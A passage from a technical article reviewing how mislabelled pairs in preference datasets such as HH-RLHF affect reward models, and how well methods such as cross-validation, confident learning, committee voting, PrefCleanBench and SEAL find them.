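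Even without added flips, this model's accuracy on the test set was only about 67%, judging by how far its accuracy fell to reach chance. It therefore disagreed with roughly one label in three, a higher rate than most of the error estimates above. Many of those disagreements must have been the model's mistakes or differences of taste.

Random errors can also make a region look systematically mislabelled when it isn't. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped. Such a model will tend to disagree with labels that favour the shorter response. Someone searching for features that go with disagreement would then find "the chosen response is shorter" and might blame the labellers, though the errors had nothing to do with length.

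### Errors that depend on the content

Most real labelling mistakes are probably unlike random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content of the pair and how the two responses relate. Wu's experiments suggest that it matters which pairs are flipped. When he flipped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest leads, the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when he flipped half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the widest leads changed its choice on 23%, about the same as flipping 30% at random.

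Oyen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which errors do the most harm. They trained a small neural network on points in a plane that belonged to ten overlapping classes. Random errors had little effect on its accuracy, but accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong when the errors fell on the points that belonged most clearly to their class. Wrong labels packed into an otherwise clear area create a false boundary around it, which the network learns, much like the separate fit in region C. Wu's pairs with wide leads may have been less harmful because their features also occurred in many pairs whose labels he left alone, though neither experiment settles this.

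On photographs the difference was smaller. Oyen and colleagues used a standard ten-class image set to test several methods for handling wrong labels, including CleanLab, which removes suspect examples before training. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy after CleanLab was about 88% whether the errors depended on the individual image or only on its class. When 60% were wrong and the errors went to two similar-looking classes, accuracy was 57% with image-dependent errors and 73% with class-dependent ones. The pattern of errors therefore affects accuracy, but sometimes only slightly when error rates are low.

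Two more recent experiments compare random with "systematic" errors in preference data, and both are easy to misread. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of ten LLM judges to predict ratings from simulated people. R², the share of variation in the ratings that the system explained, started at around 0.58 and stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the simulated raters added random noise. It fell below 0.40 when half of them rated consistently too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores.

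That fits the idea that systematic errors do more damage, but the two figures refer to different levels of contamination. Sprejer and colleagues also predicted ratings, not choices between two responses. A rater who adds two points to every score, or squeezes a scale of 0 to 10 into 2 to 8, still ranks the responses in the same order. These distortions hurt a system that predicts ratings but would leave preference labels unchanged, because a bias can change a choice only if it favours one of the two responses.

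In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) seem to find the reverse, that systematic errors are nearly harmless. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 labels that record the strength of a preference on seven levels, from strongly for one response to strongly for the other. In one condition they replaced labels with a random level, and in the other they shifted labels by one level.

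| Share of labels altered | Accuracy on RewardBench, random level | Accuracy on RewardBench, shifted one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

RewardBench is a public test for reward models, on which guessing would score 50%. The shifted labels did almost no harm, but the shifts went up or down with equal probability and so favoured neither response. A shift of one level also can't reverse a preference, and at worst turns a slight preference into a tie. This noise isn't systematic label error in the sense used here, although Afsharrad and colleagues call it systematic.

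The random condition was also milder than it looks, because a random level is as likely to keep the original direction of a preference as to reverse it. Altering half the labels therefore reversed only about 21% of the preferences. The experiment does give some evidence against memorising, since the model fitted its training labels less well as the share of shifted labels grew, while its performance on unaltered validation data stayed nearly constant.

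### Does the rule carry over?

Flipping labels at random doesn't test whether a model still applies a rule learned from good labels in a region where the labels are bad. The most closely related large body of evidence comes from weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's error-prone labels and see whether it outperforms the weaker model. Anthropic describes the hope that the strong model will do the task better, and the fear that it will copy the weaker model's mistakes.

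Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first major experiments at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

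A student that only imitates its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if every label had been correct scores 1.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they could have reached with correct labels. But on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if a teacher were right on 60% of pairs and the student could have reached 75% with correct labels, recovering 10% of the gap would take the student to 61.5%.

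Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their teachers. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if the student copies some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 85%. Even if the student agrees with every correct label, it must also agree with wrong labels on at least 15% of the examples, which is half of the teacher's mistakes. A search for labels the student disagrees with would miss these mistakes.

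Some of the copying happened late in training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Since no examples had been repeated, the student was learning the pattern of its teacher's errors rather than memorising repeated examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have improved the recovered share by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak required correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, ordinary training would lead the student to imitate its teacher perfectly. More labels from the same people could therefore make a mislabelled region harder for a developer to find.

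Larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Later results are mixed. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that agreement between teacher and student fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 as student size increased, and takes this as a sign that ordinary training encourages students to imitate their teachers, possibly including their errors.

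Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the typical recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. They didn't find a comparable remedy for reward models. The method can also reinforce the student's errors when the label is right and the student is wrong.

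*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to treat disagreement as a useful signal. It finds that a student's improvement over its teacher grows with how much the two disagree, so a student that always agrees can't improve at all. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that the improvement comes from complementary knowledge. In its example, a student that scores 60% reaches 75% by training on a teacher that scores 70%, which would be possible if each had learned things the other hadn't. If so, a reward model can correct labellers about facts it picked up from its earlier training on text, but it can do little about errors caused by gaps in knowledge that it shares with them. Shared gaps are a particular worry when an LLM judge supplied the labels and the reward model started from a similar language model.

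None of these experiments exactly matches the case of region C. A weak teacher makes mistakes throughout the data, while in the example the other 9,600 pairs are mostly labelled correctly, which gives the model a much better chance of learning the rule. The 10% figure may therefore be too pessimistic. But the experiments may be too optimistic in another respect. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn a great deal about people from their training text, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors.

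A developer who suspects a region can make carry-over more likely by leaving that region out of training. Anthropic recommends research on a related idea, training on easy tasks with reliable labels in the hope that the model will also do well on hard ones. In the example, a model trained without region C cannot learn C's exception. If it predicts the correct answers there, its disagreement with the labels rises from 30% to 70%, while the same procedure leaves region B at 30%.

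A rise like this shows that the region's labels depart from the general rule, but the labels may still be correct. A model trained only on harmless requests, where a helpful answer beats a refusal, may predict that the helpful answer also wins when someone asks for a stranger's home address. It would then disagree with nearly every label in that region, even though all of them would be correct under a policy that protects privacy.

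## Methods that flag single suspect labels

The simplest way to look for wrong labels with a trained model is to score the labels one at a time. The model predicts a probability p for the recorded choice, and the label's suspicion score is 1 − p, or anything else that rises as p falls, such as the training loss. The developer sorts the labels by score, chooses a cut-off, then flips the labels above it, drops those pairs, or gives them less weight in training. For the study-advice pair that Wang and colleagues class as incorrect, p was about 0.003, so any sensible cut-off would flag it.

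The result depends heavily on whether the comparison model that produces p was trained on the label itself, on the rest of the same dataset, or on a different dataset. For HH-RLHF alone, published estimates of the share of suspect labels range from 7% to 39%.

### Held-out predictions

A model that has memorised a wrong label will give it a high p. Cross-validation avoids this. The developer divides the pairs into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them, uses it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeats the process until every pair has a held-out prediction. This takes five training runs instead of one.

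In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much the probability a reward model gives a recorded choice depends on whether the model was trained on that pair. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM and another 25 on subsets of Community Alignment, a dataset in which users pick the best of four responses from one chatbot. Each pair was in the training data of 20 of its dataset's 25 models. If those 20 gave a recorded choice an average probability of 0.95 and the other five gave it 0.30, a developer would trust the label after consulting the 20 but suspect it after consulting the five.

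For the vast majority of pairs, p was higher when the pair had been in the training data, and by the end of training the models had memorised most pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes, though accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, so models trained in the ordinary way probably memorise less. Even after one pass, the models matched only 65% of unseen labels in PRISM and 72% in Community Alignment, so flagging every label that disagreed with a model not trained on it would flag about a third of the data.

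The researchers also kept each user's pairs together, so that no model predicted the choices of someone whose other choices it had trained on. This precaution is sensible because a model trained on a labeller's other labels can learn that person's habitual errors and repeat them. However, it also makes unusual but genuine tastes look more suspicious.

Held-out predictions are also biased towards long, complex and compliant responses, because the models relied on simple cues when judging unseen pairs. The PRISM pairs that they could predict only after training on them tended to have a chosen response that was brief, sometimes a single word, or that was a refusal. A list of suspects drawn from held-out predictions will therefore contain many labels that favour short answers and refusals, including correct ones. It will also flag strong preferences nearly as often as weak ones, because the strength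 of preference that PRISM users reported made little difference to p on unseen pairs, except at the extremes.

Some people's labels will look more suspect than others'. In Community Alignment, held-out predictions were much less accurate for users with at most a secondary education. Neither their English nor their choice of topics explained the gap, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed to include more people with less schooling. Dropping the labels that a model fails to predict would partly undo that recruitment.

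These findings come from small models with a billion parameters, and five held-out predictions per pair leave a good deal of noise. A reduced version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions. The findings are associations, so they don't establish that length or compliance caused any given prediction.

### Setting the cut-off by confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces a fixed cut-off such as p = 0.5 with a threshold for each class, to adjust for how high the model's probabilities tend to be. The threshold is the average probability that the model gives the class, in held-out predictions, on examples that carry its label. Suppose the classes are "good response" and "bad response", and responses labelled good receive an average probability of 0.7 for good. A response labelled bad is then suspect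 if the model gives it at least 0.7 for good. Counting the suspect labels in both classes gives an estimate of the error rates.

The method assumes that the chance of error depends only on the class, which isn't true of systematic label errors.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, the software that implements confident learning, on five preference datasets.

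| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two highest of these figures should not be read as estimates of noise, although Pan and colleagues read them that way. The sample count for HH-RLHF is exactly twice its number of training pairs, so the method seems to have evaluated each response separately. A poor response is then labelled "good" if it beat a worse one. When a model classifies that response as bad, the model and the labeller who chose it are both correct, so the 39% is not the share of preference labels that are wrong.

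A classifier that had learned nothing would flag about half of the labels in a balanced dataset. The 47.8% flagged in SHP may therefore mostly reflect the difficulty of predicting whether people preferred a response without seeing the alternative. The 1.4% flagged in PKU-SafeRLHF does not mean that its labels are right, because a consistent bias also makes labels easy to predict.

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, drops suspect labels during training instead of beforehand. It matches each labelled response to one of the model's predictions, and the cost of a match is

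distance in meaning between the two responses + difference between the label and the predicted score

A label is easy to match if the model gives similar responses similar scores. The method matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the samples that are hardest to match. In an artificial example, it excluded all the noisy labels once κ was lowered to 0.6. The paper reports better results than competing methods on several benchmarks. But a developer with real data doesn't know the right κ, and a correct label that conflicts with neighbouring labels is as hard to match as a wrong one.

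### Averaging an ensemble

One model's prediction depends partly on accidents of training, such as the order of the data. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaging the models' score gaps reduces this dependence. The average contradicted the label for a quarter of the pairs. But the models had trained on the same pairs they scored, so that quarter would not include any wrong labels they had memorised.

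As a check, the researchers took the validation set, which the models hadn't trained on, sorted its pairs by average gap, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the largest gaps, 54.4% where the gap was near zero and only 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. The average gap is clearly informative, but GPT-4 is a model rather than a careful human reader, and it may share the ensemble's biases.

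Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into tenths by score and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made the models trained on them considerably better. The researchers conclude that many of the original labels in those two tenths were wrong.

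Wang and colleagues' experiment would have come out much the same if the labels in the lowest tenths had been right. They selected these pairs because the labels contradict the rule that the ensemble learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on these pairs learns the opposite rule, so it does worse than guessing on the validation labels, most of which follow the ensemble's rule. Flipping the labels helps for the same reason. Both results would also appear if the labels were the honest choices of people with minority tastes.

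Averaging also cannot remove anything that all ten models learned from the same labels, because it cancels only the chance differences between them.

### Down-weighting by the chance that a label is right

Flipping and dropping treat a label as either trustworthy or not. Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues also used, trusts every label a little less. It replaces the usual loss with

L = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

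so that with α at 0.1 the loss on a pair is lowest when p is 0.9. The model then gains nothing by pushing the score gap beyond about 2.2. Smoothing stops a single wrong label from pulling very hard, but it weakens right and wrong labels alike.

A more selective approach estimates a separate probability for each label. If a labeller is right with probability a, and the model gives the recorded choice the probability p, Bayes' rule gives

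P(label is right) = ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

If p is 0.2, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time has a 69% chance of being right, but a label from someone who is right 60% of the time has only a 27% chance. RE-PO, a method for training chatbots on noisy preferences, weights each label in the loss by an estimate of this kind and updates the estimate during training. In one of its published examples the estimate is about 0.037, which corresponds to a p of about 0.004 for a labeller who is right 90% of the time.

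A label with a weight of 0.037 has almost no influence on training. Every fault in p, including any bias towards long answers, also affects the weight, so the weight is not a measured error probability, although it looks like one. If such a bias gives little weight to correct labels that favour short answers, those labels can do little to correct the model.

### A committee of outside models

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using reward models that others have trained on different data. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight public reward models with high benchmark scores to check every pair in HH-RLHF. Each model that scored the rejected response higher counted as a vote against the label.

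All eight committee members voted against 7.1% of the labels, and between five and seven voted against another 18.7%. Only 37% of labels had unanimous support. A majority opposed 39% of labels in the harmlessness part of the dataset and 21% in the helpfulness part. One label that all eight opposed came from a conversation in which a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The labeller preferred a response that advised talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

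| Comparison model | What counts as suspect | Share of HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models trained on HH-RLHF (Wang and colleagues) | Negative average score gap | About 25% of pairs |
| Eight public reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | All eight oppose the label | 7.1% of pairs |
| Eight public reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | At least five oppose the label | 25.8% of pairs |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | Confident contrary prediction | 39.0% of single responses |

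Yeh and colleagues also had people check the results, using 40 pairs from each of four groups, which ranged from labels the whole committee opposed to labels it unanimously supported. Three annotators judged each pair and could answer that both responses were good or both bad. Annotators supported a label more often when more of the committee supported it. The researchers then read three kinds of problem case and traced them to six sources of unreliability.

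| Source of unreliability | All eight models and the annotators oppose the label | Annotators call both responses bad | Annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
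| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% covers only pairs where the annotators also opposed the label, so it is not the error rate among all labels that the whole committee rejects. The percentages in that column fit a base of 33 pairs, which would mean that 21 of the 40 sampled labels, or about half, were plain mistakes. That is still a far higher rate than among labels picked at random, but the sample is small, and flipping the entire group would presumably spoil some good labels.

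The committee's eight models are also not fully independent. The appendix lists HH-RLHF among the training data of five of them, although Yeh and colleagues prefer outside models because they are less likely to have learned the dataset's own errors. If any of the five had memorised a wrong label, the vote against it could not be unanimous. Six of the eight trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. Eight independent models that were each wrong on a fifth of pairs would all be wrong on about three pairs in a million. Models trained on the same data can all be wrong much more often, so a unanimous vote from this committee is weaker evidence than one from eight independent models.

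To test the effect of cleaning, Yeh and colleagues trained chatbots on several versions of HH-RLHF and had a ninth reward model score their answers.

| Treatment | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Drop labels that all eight models oppose | 5.49 |
| Flip those labels | 6.00 |
| Drop all labels that at least five oppose | 7.14 |
| Flip all of those | 7.40 |
| Flip the unanimous cases, drop the other majority cases about harmlessness, keep the rest | 7.32 |

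Source-aware cleaning, in the last row, is the researchers' own method. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers at least as good as those of the uncleaned version on 77 of 100 prompts. Simply flipping every label that a majority opposed led to a slightly higher reward.

Dropping the group with the clearest mistakes raised the reward by only 0.19, the smallest contribution of any group. Most of the gain came from pairs on which the committee was divided, where Yeh and colleagues more often found subjective requests, differing criteria and two bad responses.

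### PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies each method to four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. It then compares a chatbot trained on the cleaned data with one trained on the original data. The main experiments use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether cleaning improves a reward model.

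It measures the average score that an outside reward model gives the chatbot's answers. It also measures the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judges the new chatbot's answer at least as good as the old one's. The table gives the average scores, which can be compared only within a column.

| How the method picks pairs | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
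|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest average score gap from eight models trained on the dataset | Drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest average score gap from eight models trained on the dataset | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
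| All six outside reward models oppose the label | Drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six outside reward models oppose the label | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| More than half of the six oppose the label | Drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| More than half of the six oppose the label | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompt has few topic tags | Drop | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
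| Prompt's tags are already covered by others | Drop | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prompt helps too little or too much in predicting the chosen response | Drop | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Lowest gap between the two responses on that measure | Drop | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Lowest gap between the two responses on that measure | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Dropping the labels that most of the outside models disagreed with was the only method that raised the reward on all four datasets. The five methods that flipped labels raised the reward in 3 of 20 cases, one of them only slightly, while the five corresponding methods that dropped labels raised it in 13.

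If 60 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, flipping all 100 corrects those 60 but makes the other 40 wrong, while dropping all 100 removes the 60 errors along with 40 correct labels. When fewer than half of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all introduces more errors than it fixes. Flipping also can't repair a pair in which both responses are harmful or the prompt makes no sense.

The gains from majority voting carried over fairly well to other training algorithms and base models. Yeh and Li repeated the test with eight training algorithms, and the reward rose in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With five base models, it rose in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Every base model improved on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. Keeping only the prompts with many tags raised the reward in just 10 of the same 20 cases.

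Small differences in these results mean little. Yeh and Li don't report how much the scores vary between repeated training runs, but they seem to vary a lot. On HelpSteer2, dropping the 10% of pairs with the lowest score gaps gave a reward of 5.66, and dropping 20% gave 6.53. For the methods that need such a percentage, the benchmark reports the best result from four settings, which inflates their scores. Chatbots trained on the uncleaned HH-RLHF with the same base model, algorithm and scoring model, but somewhat different training settings, got a reward of 5.30 in the 2024 study and 6.00 in this one, a larger difference than many of the gains from cleaning.

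### Why a higher score doesn't show that the labels were wrong

Yeh and Li acknowledge that without correct labels to compare against, they can't say how many wrong labels a method catches or how many right ones it flags, so they evaluate the resulting chatbot instead. But a chatbot can improve for reasons unrelated to wrong labels, as one example in the benchmark shows.

The two tagging methods don't use the labels. They keep 6,000 prompts with many tags or varied ones and discard the rest, which is most of HH-RLHF. Keeping the prompts with the most tags still produced the highest win-tie rate of any method on that dataset, 76%, against 70.5% for majority voting. Because this method ignores the labels, its high score isn't evidence that the discarded labels were wrong, and a similar rise after dropping suspect labels isn't evidence of error either.

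Majority voting may work partly in the same way. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. They found that many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions, and requests for product descriptions that supplied no product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Dropping pairs with poor prompts can be a good idea, but it isn't the same as finding mislabelled pairs.

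The PKU-SafeRLHF results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains come from removing wrong labels. The most suspect labels are those that all six models oppose, and majority voting drops these along with many others. Dropping only the most suspect labels cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while dropping the larger set raised it to 8.48. If wrong labels had been the main problem, removing the most suspect ones should have helped at least a little.

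The measures also favour some methods. The win-tie rate counts ties as successes, so if a fifth of the comparisons between two equally good chatbots are ties, each scores 60% rather than 50%. On UltraFeedback all 13 methods had a win-tie rate of at least 58%, although only three raised the average reward.

A similar problem affects the accuracy that Yeh and colleagues report for HH-Clean, their cleaned version of HH-RLHF. A model trained on the original data predicted 72% of the labels in the original test set, and one trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% of the labels in the HH-Clean test set. If the cleaning also changed the test labels to match the committee's votes, those labels would be easier to predict even if the changes were wrong.

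Finally, the evaluation may share the biases of the cleaning methods. GPT-4o uses the same prompt to pick the suspect labels for one method and to judge the win-tie rate for all of them. Yeh and Li report high agreement between its verdicts and human judgement on 50 pairs of answers, which suggests it is generally competent but can't rule out a shared bias. The average reward comes from a scoring model outside the voting committee, but that model is of the same kind as the committee's members and may well have learned similar preferences. If they all favour long answers too much, the committee will vote against correct labels that rank a shorter answer higher, the chatbot will learn to write longer answers, and the scoring model will give it a higher average reward.

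## Finding the features that go with disagreement

Checking labels one at a time has a limit that a better model can't remove. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a careful labeller prefers the lower-scored response about once in 10,000 pairs when the score gap is 9.2. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model with one label per pair, no method can reliably recover flipped labels unless the score gap is on the order of log n, where n is the number of pairs. For HH-RLHF, log n is about 12, while the study-advice pair had a gap of only 5.86.

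Searching for regions avoids this limit because it combines evidence across pairs. If a model disagrees with 30% of the labels in a region of 400 pairs and with 11% elsewhere, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if no single label in the region stands out.

### The procedure

1. Get a held-out prediction for every pair, and mark the pairs where it differs from the label.
2. Describe every pair by a list of features.
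3. Measure how strongly each feature goes with disagreement among pairs that are alike in length difference and in how close the two responses are.
4. Test the strongest features again on pairs set aside at the start, with a correction for the number of tests.
5. Draw a random sample from each region that passes, for people to review.

A developer can find the features in three ways. One is to list them by hand and compute them with simple code, which works for word counts or bullet points. Another is to have an LLM judge annotate features that need some understanding, such as whether a response refuses or sounds confident. The third is to turn each pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and look for clusters. Clusters can reveal regions that nobody thought to list, but somebody has to work out what the pairs in a cluster have in common. Sparse autoencoders,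 which the next section covers, make embeddings easier to interpret.

A feature that depends on the label can be associated with disagreement even when no label is wrong. "The chosen response is shorter" is such a feature, whereas "one response is shorter" is true or false whichever response the labeller chose. Suppose labellers have good reasons to choose the shorter response half the time, and the model predicts the longer one on 60% of pairs, independently of the labels. It will then disagree with 60% of the labels that favour the shorter response and 40% of those that favour the longer one. Real models do tend to favour longer responses. When Wu swapped half the labels, so that they carried no information, the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length.

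Length also needs a control because it overlaps with other features. Refusals, for example, are often shorter than the answers they compete with. A regression can separate the two:

log-odds of disagreement = a + b × feature + c × length difference + d × closeness

Here b is the association that remains between the feature and disagreement when the length difference and the closeness are the same.

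The search needs to control for how close the two responses are, because nearly identical responses leave the labeller and the model little to go on. They will disagree on up to half of such pairs without either being wrong in any useful sense. Measuring closeness by the model's own score gap can hide the errors that the developer is looking for. In the example of 10,000 pairs, a model that fits regions B and C separately is 70% confident in both and disagrees with 30% of the labels, as expected at that confidence, so neither region looks unusual after the control. If the general rule carries over, and the model is as confident in these regions as elsewhere, it should disagree with 10% of the labels but disagrees with 30% in B and 70% in C. Controlling for the score gap therefore makes these regions easier to find when the rule carries over, but hides them when it doesn't. The similarity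 of the two texts is a safer measure, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned from the labels.

### Ranking regions B and C

A common measure of association between two yes-or-no properties is the correlation φ (phi). For a region and disagreement it can be written as

φ = (d_in − d_out) × √[ s(1 − s) / (d(1 − d)) ]

where d_in and d_out are the disagreement rates inside and outside the region, d is the overall rate, and s is the region's share of all pairs. If the general rule carries over, region C gives

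(0.70 − 0.1125) × √[ (0.04 × 0.96) / (0.136 × 0.864) ] = 0.5875 × 0.572 ≈ 0.34

and if the model fits C separately, it gives

(0.30 − 0.1125) × √[ (0.04 × 0.96) / (0.12 × 0.88) ] = 0.1875 × 0.603 ≈ 0.11

| What the model does | Region | Wrong labels | Rate inside | Rate outside | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the rule over | C (400 pairs) | 280 | 70% | 11.3% | 0.34 |
| Carries the rule over | B (600 pairs) | 180 | 30% | 12.6% | 0.12 |
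| Fits each group separately | C (400 pairs) | 280 | 30% | 11.3% | 0.11 |
| Fits each group separately | B (600 pairs) | 180 | 30% | 10.9% | 0.14 |

In the last two rows, B ranks above C even though C is the worse region. Both have the same disagreement rate, and B ranks higher mainly because it is larger. A developer with time to review only one region would choose B and leave the 280 wrong labels in C uncorrected.

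The table also makes the search look easier than it is, because it treats regions B and C as features that the developer can observe. C contains pairs in which the correct answer is hesitant and the incorrect one is confident, so identifying it requires knowing which answer is correct. Without a reference standard, the developer can see only that one response is more confident than the other. Suppose 2,000 pairs differ in this way: all 400 in C and 1,600 ordinary ones. If the rule carries over, the disagreement rate is 22% among these pairs and 11.5% elsewhere, and φ falls from 0.34 to 0.12. If the model fits C separately, the rates are 14% and 11.5%, and φ is only 0.03.

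### Many features and small regions

With 10,000 pairs, a correlation of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that an irrelevant feature would show a correlation at least this strong about twice in a thousand tests. This is weaker evidence when a developer has tested many features. Testing 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level will produce about 50 that seem to matter. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A p-value of 0.002 is still significant after correcting for 20 features, but not for 100.

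The more features a developer tests, the larger a region must be for the search to detect it. The following table gives the approximate number of pairs a region needs for an 80% chance of detection when the model disagrees with 12% of the labels outside the region.

| Disagreement rate in the region | Testing 1 feature | Testing 20 | Testing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 22% | 100 | 180 | 280 |
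| 17% | 360 | 670 | 1,070 |

Running 1,000 tests instead of one roughly triples the number of pairs a region needs, which is manageable in a large dataset. Halving the gap between the region and the rest of the data roughly quadruples that number. A region that makes up 1% of HH-RLHF has about 1,600 pairs, enough for every cell of the table, but in a dataset of 10,000 pairs it would have 100.

Combinations of features are harder to check. Twenty yes-or-no features taken three at a time define 9,120 regions, many of them tiny. If each feature is present in 10% of pairs, independently of the others, only about 10 pairs in 10,000 have any given three. A disagreement rate of 30% in such a region would mean three disagreements when about one was expected.

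The developer can reduce the number of tests to correct for by setting half of the pairs aside. They can search the other half freely, then test the best 20 candidates on the held-out half and correct for only those 20 tests. However, each half contains only half of every region. The split should keep pairs with the same prompt together, and preferably pairs from the same labeller, or the held-out half will partly repeat the half already searched.

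A reviewer who checked 50 random pairs from each region, including pairs where the model and the label agree, would expect to find about 15 wrong labels in B and 35 in C, whatever the model had learned. The correlations help to choose which regions to sample, and the results can then correct the correlations' ranking of those regions.

### SEAL

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) is the published study closest to this procedure. It examined all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One model was trained on three other datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF, so comparing them shows what HH-RLHF added.

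GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of the 321,600 responses for 19 features, mostly by answering yes or no. The researchers had tried a scale from 1 to 3, but its ratings were inconsistent. They call two of the features, helpfulness and harmlessness, target features, which are the values the dataset is meant to teach. The other 17 are spoiler features, such as eloquence and a positive tone, which a reward model may learn to reward by accident.

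A feature's imprint is the number of points by which it raises a response's score, other features being equal. The researchers estimated the imprints with the regression

r = α + Σ β(feature) × [1 if the response has the feature, otherwise 0] + error

where α is a separate constant for each pair, so that the comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. In the longer 2024 preprint of *SEAL*, Revel and colleagues also list how much each feature adds to disagreement between the second model and the label.

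| Feature | Imprint before HH-RLHF | Imprint after | Disagreement if the chosen response has it | Disagreement if the rejected response has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | −0.091 | +0.114 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | −0.105 | +0.090 |
| Refuses | −0.12 | 0.61 | −0.115 | +0.135 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | −0.084 | +0.117 |
| Breaches privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | +0.082 | −0.078 |
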